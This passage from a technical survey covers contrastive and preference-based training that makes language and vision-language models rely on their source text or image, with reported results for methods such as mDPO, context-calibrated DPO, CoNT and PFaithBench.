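On Object HalBench, mDPO cut Bunny's hallucination rate from 44.3 to 27.0 per cent, while ordinary DPO had slightly increased it. Part of the improvement came from mentioning fewer objects, since a description that leaves out doubtful objects will contain fewer invented ones. Coverage on AMBER fell from 74.1 to 67.4 per cent. Omission is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because coverage fell by about a tenth while the rate of AMBER responses with invented objects fell by more than a third. For LLaVA, coverage with mDPO was lower than with DPO but slightly higher than the untrained model's.

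About half of Bunny's gain on MMHalBench comes from one of the eight question types, adversarial questions that make a false assumption about the image. The score on these rose from 1.50 to 4.17. A model that answers from the question alone will accept the false assumption, so closer use of the image should help most on these questions. Experts who compared the DPO and mDPO versions of Bunny preferred the DPO version's answer on 11 per cent of the questions and judged the mDPO version's answer as good or better on the rest.

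Removing the anchor raised Bunny's Object HalBench rate from 27.0 per cent to 34.3, and removing the conditional loss raised it to 40.3. Compared with DPO, the anchor alone lowered the rate by 4 points, the conditional loss alone by 10, and the two together by 17. Wang and colleagues also tried additional anchors that push probabilities down. One on the rejected response raised the rate to 29.3 per cent, and another on the preferred response under the poor image raised it further, to 34.7. Making a good response improbable under the poor source is therefore not useful in itself.

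### Does the conditional loss follow from DPO?

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object that the conditional loss departs from the mathematics of DPO. Z(x) cancels only when both responses have the same source. With two images, the difference between the rewards contains an extra term, β log [Z(x)/Z(x′)], which the conditional loss omits even though it is unknown and varies across training examples.

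Their alternative, SymMPO, finds a similar image x′, obtains a correct response y′ for it, and compares the two responses under each image:

L_pair = − log σ(β s(x, y) − β s(x, y′)) − log σ(β s(x′, y′) − β s(x′, y))

Each comparison involves one image, so Z cancels in both. Every response is preferred once and rejected once, so a preference for y regardless of the image lowers one loss term and raises the other. Only a preference that changes with the image lowers both. Liu and colleagues add an ordinary DPO loss, an anchor for each correct response, and a penalty that keeps the two margins similar in size.

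Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared these methods under the same conditions in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model and averaged its scores over five benchmarks. They made the second image either by generating a new one from a description or by editing one detail of the original.

| Method | Generated images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
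| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 |
| SymMPO (without an additional DPO term) | 61.50 | 62.11 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 |

The untrained model scored 59.14. mDPO still beat DPO when tested independently, but only by 1 to 2 points. On a second model, the margin was 0.7 points with generated images and 0.2 with edited ones. SymMPO and mDPO scored within 0.2 points of each other throughout, so SymMPO's more rigorous derivation made little practical difference here.

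IC-VCO, Deng and colleagues' own method, puts both images in one input and adds an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". The right answer then depends on the instruction, and Z cancels because the two responses share the same input. A second part of the objective trains on single images, because that is how people will use the model. An anchor is essential here too. Removing it lowered the average from 63.35 to 61.15, by far the largest drop from removing any one component.

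Deng and colleagues also tried to measure the harm from the missing Z term. A version that used only the swapped-image comparison scored 1.97 points below ordinary DPO with generated images and 0.56 below with edited ones. This shows that comparing images is a poor substitute for comparing responses. It does not isolate the effect of the missing Z term, because the swapped-image loss also gives the model no example of a wrong response. The conditional loss can also be justified without DPO or the Z term, as a contrastive objective that makes a text better evidence for its source.

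### Contextual preference gain

A preference pair and a source pair can also form a single measure. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, start from the preference score, which is the quantity inside the DPO loss:

D(x) = β s(x, y_w) − β s(x, y_l)

Their full input x contains an image, a question and a helpful caption, and the degraded input x′ lacks the caption. Contextual preference gain is the difference between the two scores:

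CPG = D(x) − D(x′)

CPG is positive if the caption strengthens the model's preference for the correct response over the one with invented objects. Ko and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and RDPO, and calculated CPG for 2,000 training examples. The values clustered near zero for all three methods. Across several models, a higher CPG was associated with fewer invented objects on both Object HalBench and AMBER.

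A CPG near zero after training means that DPO has not increased the model's use of the caption, but the model may still use it, so Ko and colleagues' conclusion that DPO is "context-blind" needs care. Their appendix rewrites CPG in terms of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which here is the amount by which the caption raises the log-probability of a response, given the image and question. CPG is β times the PMI of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, less the same quantity under the reference model. An untrained copy of the reference model therefore has a CPG of exactly zero, however well it uses captions.

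Results from the same paper suggest that the caption does affect what ordinary DPO learns. When LLaVA was trained by DPO without captions, 27.4 per cent of its responses on Object HalBench contained invented objects. C-DPO, which applies the same loss to inputs that include the captions, reduced this to 5.9 per cent. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the rate fell from 6.0 to 2.5 per cent. When Ko and colleagues hid a random 30 per cent of the captions during training, C-DPO's rate for Qwen rose to 9.6 per cent, which indicates that the method benefits from captions. CPG also measures only the effect of the caption. Both inputs include the image, so CPG does not test for the blindness to images that Wang and colleagues found.

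A measure without a reference model would avoid the first difficulty. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) uses one for text. It takes two contexts, one with evidence for the year 2024 and one with evidence for 2029, and two answers that differ only in the year. For each answer, it calculates how much higher the log-probability is under the first context than under the second, then subtracts one result from the other. The general popularity of either answer cancels out, so the result measures how much the model depends on the evidence.

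### How a gap can grow without better text

Ko and colleagues turn CPG into a training objective, context-calibrated DPO, with three terms:

L = L_DPO(x) + λ_c [− log σ(CPG)] + λ_u L_DPO(x′)

The first term is ordinary DPO with the full input. The second, the comparison term, widens the gap between the two preference scores. The third is DPO with the degraded input, and it keeps the correct response scored above the rejected one even when the caption is missing.

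The third term is needed because the comparison term has a bad solution as well as a good one. CPG rises if the preference becomes stronger with the caption, and it rises just as much if the preference becomes weaker without it. An invented example shows both, using the weights that Ko and colleagues chose for Qwen (0.5 for λ_c and 0.3 for λ_u):

| | Score with caption | Score without caption | CPG | Loss, first two terms | Loss, all three terms |
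|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Better use of the caption | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Spoiled score without it | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the model has learned nothing about captions and has only become worse at choosing between the responses when the caption is absent. With the first two terms alone, this lowers the loss by 0.14, and adding the third term halves that reduction to 0.07. With the weights for LLaVA, 0.3 and 0.5, the total loss would rise slightly, from 0.60 to 0.63, so training would no longer favor this change.

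The ablation fits this account. The figures are the percentages of responses with invented objects, so lower is better.

| Terms in the loss | Qwen, Object HalBench | Qwen, AMBER | LLaVA, Object HalBench | LLaVA, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with the full input | 2.5 | 17.5 | 5.9 | 14.9 |
| The same, with the comparison term | 3.5 | 18.6 | 5.9 | 15.0 |
| The same, with DPO on the degraded input | 3.3 | 22.5 | 7.1 | 15.9 |
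| All three terms | 1.6 | 16.1 | 4.8 | 13.8 |

For Qwen, adding only the comparison term to DPO made the results worse, with 3.5 per cent on Object HalBench against a baseline of 2.5. For LLaVA it changed almost nothing. Results improved only with all three terms, to 1.6 per cent for Qwen and 4.8 for LLaVA. The comparison term did not help by itself, even though it directly raised CPG, which had been associated with fewer invented objects. Good use of the source can therefore produce a high CPG, but a model can also raise its CPG without using the source better.

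This evidence for spoiling is indirect, because the ablation measures invented objects, not the two preference scores. Some of the differences are also small in absolute terms. Wang and colleagues used 300 test cases for Object HalBench, where 3.5, 2.5 and 1.6 per cent would be about ten, seven and five responses. The pattern is more convincing than any one figure because it holds across two models and two benchmarks. For Qwen, Ko and colleagues report a relative reduction of 36 per cent in responses with invented objects, which matches the table. They also report a 60 per cent reduction in the share of mentioned objects that are invented, but their figures for that measure, 1.6 and 1.0, give 37.5 per cent.

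The improvement did not reduce the models' general ability, as scores on three broader benchmarks stayed within about one point of C-DPO's. Adding the other two terms to SimPO lowered the Object HalBench rate from 3.9 to 3.3 per cent, and adding them to RDPO lowered it from 3.4 to 1.7 per cent.

Reinforcement learning can widen the gap in another harmful way. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 wrong answers to visual reasoning problems and traced 67 per cent of them to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, samples the model's own solutions, rewards correct answers, and adds a bonus when a solution is much more probable with the full image than with a copy in which, for example, 60 per cent of the patches are hidden. The bonus has no upper limit and no logistic function to flatten it, so the model may "hack"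 it until its performance collapses. The warning sign was rising entropy, meaning that the model spread its probability over more and more words, so PAPO penalises entropy with both the full and the masked image.

With this protection, PAPO improved average accuracy over eight benchmarks by 4.4 to 17.5 per cent in relative terms. The largest gain was over a baseline that collapsed late in training, so it partly reflects stability. Most of the other gains were near 5 per cent. Errors from misreading the image fell by 30.5 per cent. PAPO applies the comparison to text that the model writes itself, whereas mDPO and context-calibrated DPO score stored responses. In PAPO, the reward for correct answers also partly serves as an anchor.

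### Tests on text alone

All the results since mDPO come from models that take images as well as text. Fewer tests use text-only models, and those tests measure other things.

Such models can also overlook part of their input. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) tested models that judge which of two responses is better, with and without added context such as a specific criterion. The context generally improved their judgements, but some models at times ignored it completely and gave the same verdict as they had without it.

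*IOPO* (2024) trains models to follow instructions with many constraints, using preferences between inputs as well as outputs. The model learns which of two similar instructions a given response satisfies. In an ablation, this comparison of inputs helped about as much as the usual comparison of outputs. Comparing inputs added 1.5 per cent to the performance of Qwen2-7B and 1.4 per cent to that of Llama 3.1 8B, while comparing outputs added 2.1 and 1.28 per cent. However, the inputs were instructions, and following an instruction is a different task from staying faithful to a document.

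Ko and colleagues tried context-calibrated DPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the user's question as the full input and an empty input as the degraded one. They measured how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's answers on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. After correction for length, the rate rose from 24.1 per cent with DPO to 25.9 per cent, and from 33.5 per cent with SimPO to 34.1 per cent. They describe this as better factual alignment, but AlpacaEval 2 measures general preference and provides no source document to check the answers against. The third term also has a strange role in this setting, because it trains the model to favour the better response without knowing the question.

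*Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the preferred response to one prompt with rejected responses to other prompts in the same batch, giving more weight to pairs of similar prompts. The model scores each response under its own prompt, so the method never tests whether a text would also fit the wrong source. It also leaves the Z term unresolved, and Yin and colleagues assume this term is about equal for similar prompts.

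Whether the method beat DPO on dialogue depended on how pairs of prompts were weighted. GPT-4 compared a Mistral-7B model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, and chose the model's in 72.3 per cent of cases after DPO, 68.4 per cent when all pairs counted equally, and 78.5 per cent when similar prompts counted more. On summaries of forum posts, the gain over DPO was much smaller, from 48.8 to 50.0 per cent. GPT-4 judged which summary was better overall, not whether it was faithful or specific to its post.

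## How the irrelevant sources are chosen

Under a contrastive objective, a model only has to learn enough to tell the right source from the wrong ones, so what it learns depends largely on which wrong sources are used. The Harwick report, which announces that the ferry will close on 3 March because repairs would cost £2 million, can illustrate the ways to choose them. The text to match is "Harwick's ferry will close on 3 March."

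| Negative source | Invented example | What the model should notice | Shortcut that would also work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A report on a cheese festival | The subject is different | Look for the word "ferry" |
| Topically similar | "Denby council will close the town's ferry on 3 May, because repairs would cost £5 million." | The date is different | Look for the name "Harwick" |
| Degraded | The Harwick report with most of its words blanked out | The date is no longer legible | Detect the blanks |
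| Absent | An empty input | Nothing supports the text | Detect that the input is empty |
| Minimally edited | The Harwick report without the words "on 3 March" | The date is missing | Detect traces of the edit, such as a shorter sentence |

Each shortcut lets errors through. After training against the cheese festival, a model could still write "3 May", because the word "ferry" is enough to tell the sources apart. The town's name is enough to rule out the Denby report, so the model doesn't need to check the date there either. With an older report about the same ferry, the town's name would no longer be enough.

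With a blanked or empty input, the model can learn the shortcut of making every text improbable whenever the input is damaged, regardless of what the text says. This includes generic sentences that the remaining words still support. The cropped images in mDPO have the same weakness. An empty input is useful for estimating how common a text is, and comparing the text's probability with and without the source approximates pointwise mutual information. The estimate is rough because, without a source, a language model may spread its probability over any kind of writing, not only council news.

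The edited report comes closest to isolating one fact, because both versions have the same subject, town and cost. But it tests only the fact the editor removed, just as corrupted references test only the facts the corruption changes. In Deng and colleagues' image experiments, edited originals worked slightly better than newly generated images.

### Why random negatives teach little

A random source contributes little to training under the InfoNCE loss, because the gradient on each wrong source's score equals that source's share of the scorer's probability. Suppose the sentence about 3 March is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable under the Harwick report as under the festival report, but only e² (about 7.4) times as probable as under the edited report. The edited report then has a share of 0.12 and the festival report 0.00004, so the gradient on the edited report's score is about 3,000 times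 as large.

Early experiments on this problem used negative texts rather than negative sources. Lee, Lee and Hwang (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Conditional Text Generation*, fine-tuned T5-small, a pretrained encoder-decoder model. They condensed each source and each text into a vector and trained the model to make matching vectors point in similar directions. The simplest version used other reference texts in the batch as negatives. The pretrained model could already tell many of these from the correct text without contrastive training.

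Their method, CLAPS, builds harder negatives, which they call imposters. It takes the decoder's internal vectors H for the reference text and moves them a short distance ε in the direction that most reduces the reference's probability:

H′ = H − ε g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to H. CLAPS also builds extra positives by moving the vectors far from the source's vector while keeping the predicted words nearly the same.

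| Training | Romanian-English translation, BLEU | Question generation, BLEU | XSum summaries, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 32.43 | 21.00 | 36.10 |
| With random texts as negatives | 32.03 | 20.91 | 36.34 |
| CLAPS with imposters only | 32.55 | 21.25 | 37.72 |
| CLAPS with extra positives only | 33.50 | 21.38 | 37.49 |
| Full CLAPS | 33.96 | 21.55 | 37.89 |

Random texts slightly lowered the scores for translation and question generation but slightly raised the score for summaries. Imposters helped summaries most. In translation, they added only 0.12 to the likelihood score, and most of CLAPS's gain came from the extra positives.

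Imposters may also be easier to detect than their closeness in vector space suggests. When Lee and colleagues converted some of them back into words, the reference "Hillary's struggle was more attractive" became "Thearies' battle fight has attractive appealing". A scorer could reject that string for its bad grammar without using the source.

*CONT* (An, Feng and colleagues, 2022) takes negatives from the model's own output instead. After a period of ordinary likelihood training, CoNT generates several candidates for each source by beam search and adds them to the other texts in the batch. These candidates are fluent, on the right subject and contain the kinds of errors the model tends to make. They also become harder to tell from correct text as the model improves.

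CoNT also replaces InfoNCE with a loss over pairs of texts. It ranks all the texts by their similarity to the reference, usually measured by BLEU or a comparable score, and trains the higher-ranked text in each pair to match the source better. Both changes helped. With random texts as the only negatives, the new loss raised translation BLEU from 27.79 to 29.86, and adding the model's own outputs raised it to 30.91. On XSum, ROUGE-1 rose from 36.34 to 37.76 with the new loss and to 39.66 with the model's outputs. The choice of negatives thus mattered less than the loss in translation and more in summarisation. (These BLEU scores are on a lower scale than those in the table. On the same scale, CLAPS scored 29.41.)

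A system that trains on BLEU rankings might improve only its BLEU score, so An and colleagues also had two annotators rank 60 translations and 60 summaries. CoNT's output ranked above that of models trained with likelihood or with random negatives, but CoNT took two to four times as long to train.

Neither experiment swaps the source, so both provide only indirect evidence about negative sources. CoNT may still discourage generic text in another way. If a model writes "The council has made a decision about a local service" too often, the sentence will appear among its own candidates, and the loss will push it below candidates closer to the reference.

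### Negatives from the same document

Negative sources can come from the same long document as the relevant ones. *QONTSUM* (Sotudeh and Goharian, 2023) deals with summaries that answer a question about a meeting or a story. A meeting transcript in its data has about 9,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any one question. The system divides the transcript into overlapping 512-token segments, and a small classifier estimates how likely each segment is to contribute to the answer.

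QontSum treats a segment as positive if it contains a passage that human annotators marked as relevant. The negatives are the remaining segments that the classifier rates most highly, so they are the most misleading parts of the meeting, and they change as the classifier learns. The decoder processes the positive and negative segments separately. An InfoNCE loss then moves the decoder's representation of the whole transcript's summary towards the representations from the positive segments and away from those from the negative segments.

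For the Harwick report, the equivalent would be a long council meeting in which members discuss the ferry's closing date at one point and its paintwork at another. For a question about the date, the paintwork discussion would be a good negative because it has the same speakers, the same subject and most of the same vocabulary as the discussion of the date.

On QMSum, a collection of meetings, QontSum scored 38.42 on ROUGE-1, compared with 37.05 for the underlying summariser and 38.06 for a rival first trained on 30 million additional examples. QontSum also trains the classifier alongside the summariser, so the contrastive loss may not account for the whole gain. An annotator rated 50 summaries from QontSum and from a stronger version of the underlying summariser on five-point scales. QontSum scored higher for relevance (3.96 against 3.84) and lower for faithfulness (3.42 against 3.52), but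 both differences are too small to mean much with 50 cases.

The stories in the second dataset, SQuALITY, have no human relevance labels, so Sotudeh and Goharian labelled a segment as relevant if it shared at least six two-word sequences with the reference summary. ROUGE-1 barely changed on this dataset, from 45.68 to 45.76, and ROUGE-2 fell from 14.51 to 14.27, although ROUGE-L rose from 22.47 to 24.14. They suspect that the lack of human labels kept the first two scores down. This is plausible because a segment that gives the answer in different words fails the overlap test. A good classifier will still rate that segment highly, which makes QontSum especially likely to choose it as a negative.

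### When a negative source is partly right

Such a segment is a false negative, meaning a source that training treats as wrong although it supports the text. Related-work generation has the same problem, because a manuscript may omit a highly relevant paper for lack of space or because its authors did not know of it. The matching losses of Chen and colleagues still treat any uncited paper they receive as a mismatch.

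When two sources share content, using one as the negative for the other penalises correct statements about what they share. "A council will close a ferry because repairs cost too much" is true of both Harwick and Denby. If the Denby report is the negative, making this sentence less probable given that report reduces the loss. The model may then avoid the correct statement when it later summarises the Denby report, and favour details specific to Denby even if they matter less to a reader.

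Training also pushes hardest against false negatives. The shared sentence is equally probable under both reports, so the Denby report has a share of 0.5 in a two-way comparison, compared with 0.12 for the edited Harwick report. A larger share means a stronger push, which is useful for hard negatives but harmful for false ones.

One response is to cap the penalty. With a margin loss, training stops widening the gap in log-probability once the right source leads by a fixed amount m. If m is 1 nat, it stops when the shared sentence is 37 per cent as probable under the Denby report as under the Harwick one. InfoNCE would keep widening the gap, though ever more weakly. The stopping rule that Cho and colleagues use in question generation serves the same purpose as the margin.

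Another response is to weight the penalty so that similar sources need less separation. If the margin is m × (1 − similarity) and the two ferry reports have a similarity of 0.8, the push ends at 82 per cent. CoNT applies this principle to texts. Its margin grows with the difference in rank, so candidates of nearly equal quality need only a small gap. Mao and colleagues used a cruder precaution, skipping the two images most similar to each target.

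If the margin were weighted by overall similarity, it would nearly vanish in the one comparison that tests the date, because the Harwick report without its date is almost identical to the original. A similarity score cannot distinguish a source that supports the text from one that lacks only the fact the text needs, so someone has to check which facts each source contains.

### Removing one needed fact

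Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, built such pairs for question answering. Their benchmark, PFaithBench, gives each question two contexts, one with the information needed to answer it and one without. In one example, the question is when Massachusetts first required children to attend school. The sufficient context mentions "compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852", and the insufficient one is identical except that it has only "compulsory education". A model should answer in the first case and say "I don't know" in the second.

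The benchmark has 3,344 pairs. For questions that require several passages, Zhang and colleagues replaced one needed passage with an irrelevant one. For the other questions, a language model rewrote the context to remove the answer. Some of those contexts state invented facts, so a model that answers from memory will answer those questions incorrectly.

They tested 39 configurations of open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, counting reasoning and non-reasoning modes separately. In 35 of them, models answered without the evidence clearly more often than they abstained with it. Qwen3.6-27B in reasoning mode answered 81.4 per cent of the questions correctly when it had the evidence, but abstained on only 43.4 per cent when it did not. It did both for 33.8 per cent of the questions. The best configuration, Qwen3.5-9B in reasoning mode, did both for 64.4 per cent.

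The training studies use reinforcement learning instead of a contrastive loss to test how the choice of contexts affects what a model learns. When the context is sufficient, meaning it contains the evidence, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. When the context is insufficient, an abstention earns 1 and any answer −1. In one set-up, the sufficient contexts all came from multi-passage questions and the insufficient ones from single-passage questions. A second set-up reversed this, and a third used both a sufficient and an insufficient context for every question. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B.

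| Training contexts | Multi-passage: answers without evidence | Multi-passage: abstains despite evidence | Single-passage: answers without evidence | Single-passage: abstains despite evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Sufficient from multi-passage, insufficient from single-passage | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Sufficient from single-passage, insufficient from multi-passage | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
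| Both contexts for each question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

In the mismatched set-ups, the model learned to recognise which dataset an input came from. It answered when the input resembled the dataset that had supplied the sufficient contexts and abstained when it resembled the other. The number of passages alone could have been enough to identify the dataset. A contrastive objective that used sports reports as negatives for summaries of council reports would allow the same kind of shortcut.

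Training with paired contexts greatly reduced how often models answered without evidence on both datasets, but they abstained slightly more often when evidence was present than they had before training. Pairs also helped on questions from a third dataset that supplied no training data, where the share of questions with both contexts handled correctly rose from 45.1 to 76.0 per cent. Mismatched training was not always harmful. For Qwen3-4B, it raised that share on the multi-passage questions from 32.9 to about 46 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent with pairs. The paired set-up made two changes at once, giving each question both contexts and having each dataset supply both kinds, so the cause of the difference remains partly uncertain.

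The mix of sufficient and insufficient contexts mattered as much as their origin. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the multi-passage questions, in per cent:

| Share of training contexts with the evidence | Answers without evidence | Abstains despite evidence | Both contexts handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 84.7 | 0.0 |
| 25 | 28.8 | 12.1 | 47.9 |
| 50 | 17.8 | 13.6 | 59.1 |
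| 75 | 36.1 | 5.9 | 49.4 |
| 100 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

At either extreme, the same response earns the reward whatever the context contains, so checking the context does not increase the model's reward. An even mix gave the best or nearly the best results for all three models in this study.

Even these careful negatives include some relevant contexts. Two postgraduate students checked the rewritten contexts in the benchmark and discarded 21 to 24 per cent because they still contained the evidence. The training data came from the same procedure without the check. If the failure rate was similar, more than a fifth of the 1,997 rewritten training contexts still supported the answer, and the reward penalised the model for giving it.

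### Misleading and unrelated contexts

Training on one kind of bad context can also make a model disregard good context. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning questions that come with a hint, such as a supposed answer key. They collected cases where a model answered correctly without a hint but wrongly with a misleading one. Their method, SCOPE, applies ordinary DPO to the correct and wrong responses, using the same pair under four contexts in equal proportions: no hint, a misleading hint, a correct hint and an irrelevant hint.

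The table compares SCOPE with DPO that uses only misleading hints and with likelihood training on the correct responses under all four contexts. A "flip" is a question that the model answers correctly without a hint and wrongly with a misleading one. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, flips | Qwen3-4B, accuracy with correct hints | Llama-3.2-3B, flips | Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy with correct hints |
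|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 35.0 | 98.1 | 31.5 | 78.5 |
| DPO, misleading hints only | 19.1 | 95.4 | 23.3 | 56.4 |
| Likelihood, four contexts | 17.4 | 96.7 | 20.4 | 73.5 |
| SCOPE | 16.3 | 98.1 | 20.6 | 80.0 |

Training on misleading hints alone made both models harder to mislead, but it lowered Llama's accuracy with correct hints by 22 points, a loss that SCOPE avoided. Likelihood training on the four contexts reduced flips about as much as SCOPE did, so the preference pairs help mainly by preserving the use of correct hints. When Sun and colleagues replaced the matched pairs with unmatched and random ones, Qwen's flip rate rose from 16.3 to 23.6 per cent.

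Unlike a contrastive objective, SCOPE uses the same preferred response under every context, because the questions can be answered without the hint, whereas a summary has to change with its source. The results are therefore more relevant to balancing training contexts than to making a text specific.

In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) study how closely a context should resemble the task. They fine-tuned four language models by likelihood training with up to five worked examples in the input. In translation, each example is an English sentence with its translation. They trained some models with random examples and others with the most similar ones available.

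Models trained with random examples learned to ignore the context. Their translations hardly improved when the input included a near-duplicate of the sentence, and were then worse than those of models trained without examples. Models trained with similar examples used close matches well but were weaker when none was available. They also copied more. When Malu and colleagues shuffled the translations so that none was paired with its own source sentence, these models were the most likely to reproduce a translation unrelated to the input.

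The remedy was to mix different kinds of training input. Some had only random examples, some had only similar ones, and some had one similar example among random ones, so that the model had to identify the useful one. Some inputs also included a paraphrase of the sentence with its correct translation. Models trained on this mixture did well at all levels of similarity. Without the paraphrases, accuracy fell when a very close example was available, and without the similar examples, it fell at intermediate levels of similarity.

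Training on the most similar worked examples usually leaves a model weak at handling unrelated ones. This did not happen in a task that turns questions into database queries, because the collection was so small that the most similar examples were often hardly similar at all. A similarity search for hard negatives can fail for the same reason, although worked examples are only loosely comparable to negative sources.

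## What the comparison adds to likelihood training

The case for adding a comparison between sources to likelihood training has four steps:

1. Likelihood training uses only matched pairs, each a source with its own reference text.
2. No term in its loss rises when a text also fits other sources.
3. A model that learns this way therefore makes too little use of its source.
4. An explicit comparison between right and wrong sources corrects this.

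The statement about matched pairs is true, and the statement about the loss is true of any single pair. Across a whole dataset, however, likelihood training somewhat discourages text that fits the wrong source, so the conclusion that the model underuses its source needs separate evidence.

### What likelihood training already rewards

Given any one source, the probabilities of all possible texts add up to one. When training raises the probability of a school-meals summary given the school-meals report, the total probability of all other texts given that report must fall. That total includes the probability of the sentence about the Harwick ferry, although training never pairs that sentence with the wrong report.

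The earlier example of two council reports shows the size of this pressure. A model that ignores the source and learns only how common each text is has an average loss of 1.040 nats. A model with the right probabilities for each report has an average loss of 0.856 nats. The difference of 0.184 nats equals the mutual information between sources and texts, and this equality holds for any dataset. Likelihood training already rewards a model for using everything in the source that helps predict the text.

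A serious objection to the whole argument is that a model that fits the data perfectly already has the correct p(y|x) for every source, including the wrong ones, and these probabilities determine the pointwise mutual information. Comparing sources can't add information to such a model. It can only change which text ranks first, since the generic sentence is still slightly more probable than the specific one given the Harwick report. On this view, generic output is a fault in how the system chooses a text, not in how it was trained.

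The dialogue experiments of Li and colleagues offer some support. Their likelihood-trained network scored higher on BLEU with greedy search (4.51) than with a wide beam search (4.31), even though greedy search is worse at finding the most probable reply. The share of distinct two-word sequences was also higher with greedy search, at 0.148 compared with 0.107.

The objection also has a formal version, from work on images. Many image generators rely on classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the description and amplifies the difference. With x for the description and y for the image, guidance aims at the distribution

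p*(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) [p(y|x)/p(y)]ˢ

where s sets the strength. Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment*, trained generators on matched and mismatched pairs instead, using a loss that adds two adjustable weights to Dai and Lin's. They prove that, with unlimited model capacity and apart from a normalising constant, this training has the same target as guidance. For the Harwick report and an s of 1, the target gives the specific sentence a probability of 0.61, the generic one 0.38, and the sentence about the other report 0.01. In their experiments, one epoch of contrastive training (about 1 per cent of the original training) gave images on a par with guided ones at half the sampling cost.

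If both methods aim at the same distribution, they should also share its faults. *SCALE* (2026) reports that training methods that mimic guidance need half the computation but still over-amplify the description, which pushes images towards a few "templates" for each class. A comparison that is too strong can therefore itself produce generic output.

### Why a real model may fall short

Most replies to the objection start from the fact that real models do not fit the data perfectly. A collection of 100,000 articles with one summary each has 100,000 matched pairs but 10 billion possible pairs. Likelihood training uses only the matched pairs, so the probabilities a model gives the others depend on how it generalises. A contrastive objective also trains directly on some of the mismatched pairs. These come from the same collection and add no new data, but they change which errors training corrects.

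*Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication* (Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence from very small datasets. A captioning model had to identify which of four similar photographs a person was describing, and it updated its weights after each of 24 rounds. Its accuracy rose from 37 to 93 per cent. The updates combined a likelihood term with a contrastive term that favoured the right photograph over the other three. Without the contrastive term, the model still improved but gave the right photograph a significantly lower probability. This supports the argument from finite data, although the model was tested on identifying photographs, which the contrastive term trains directly, rather than on writing about them.

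Stock phrases also matter because they make up most of the loss. The paragraph in the earlier illustration had a loss of 378 nats. A model that can't tell whether the ferry closes in March or May loses only 0.69 nats by splitting its probability between them, less than 0.2 per cent of the total. In a comparison between two reports that differ only in the month, the shared wording cancels and the month accounts for the entire loss. Likelihood training can still learn the month eventually, but the signal is small compared with the variation in everything else. A model with limited capacity may also use it on common phrases, because learning them reduces the total loss fastest.

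These replies address errors in the model's probabilities, but the objection is about how a text is chosen using them. Methods that compare sources only during generation can help distinguish these two causes because they don't change the generator that likelihood training produced. If such a method fixes the generic output, the generator's probabilities already contained the necessary information.

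### Reranking by mutual information

Li and colleagues kept mutual information out of training partly because it would have meant training a new network for every weight λ. Besides the score described earlier, log p(y|x) − λ log p(y), they used a second one:

(1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y)

By Bayes' rule, the two versions rank replies in the same order if all the probabilities are exact. In practice they rely on different networks. The version with p(y) needs a language model that has no access to the message. Li and colleagues applied the p(y) penalty only to the first few words, because ungrammatical passages tended to come later in a reply. The version with p(x|y) needs a reverse model, which can score only complete replies, so beam search first produces a list of candidates and the reverse model then reorders them.

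On Twitter conversations, the language-model version raised BLEU from 4.31 to 4.86, and the reverse model raised it to 5.22. The share of distinct two-word sequences rose from 0.107 to 0.175 with the language-model version and to 0.270 with the reverse model. Human judges, who were told to prefer the more specific reply, favoured the reverse model's choices by a small but statistically significant margin. All versions used the same generator, so it had already assigned these better replies a fairly high probability.

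But reranking can't recover a reply that is missing from the list. On film subtitles, four stock sentences made up 32 per cent of the ordinary system's output. The language-model version, which acts during the search, raised BLEU from 1.28 to 1.74, while the reverse model reached only 1.44. Li and colleagues suggest that the candidates it reranked were already too dull. *Learning to Decode for Future Success* (2017) likewise warns that reranking after the search is sometimes too late, and cites work in which it helped short sequences but not longer ones. Training could have an advantage because it changes which texts the search finds. Reranking also takes a lot of computation. Jiang and de Rijke point to the time needed to train the reverse model, and even with a narrower beam of 20, the lists of Li and colleagues averaged 173 candidates.

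### Speakers and listeners

Linguists use the term pragmatics for the study of how context shapes what people mean and understand. In computational versions, a speaker chooses words that will lead a listener to the right conclusion. Shen, Fried and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatically Informative Text Generation*, brought this approach to summaries and to restaurant descriptions written from lists of attributes. Their base speaker S₀(y|x) is an ordinary text generator, and a listener L(x|y) infers the source from the text. One of their two pragmatic speakers uses a separate network as the listener and ranks finished texts by

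S₁(y|x) = L(x|y)^λ · S₀(y|x)^(1−λ)

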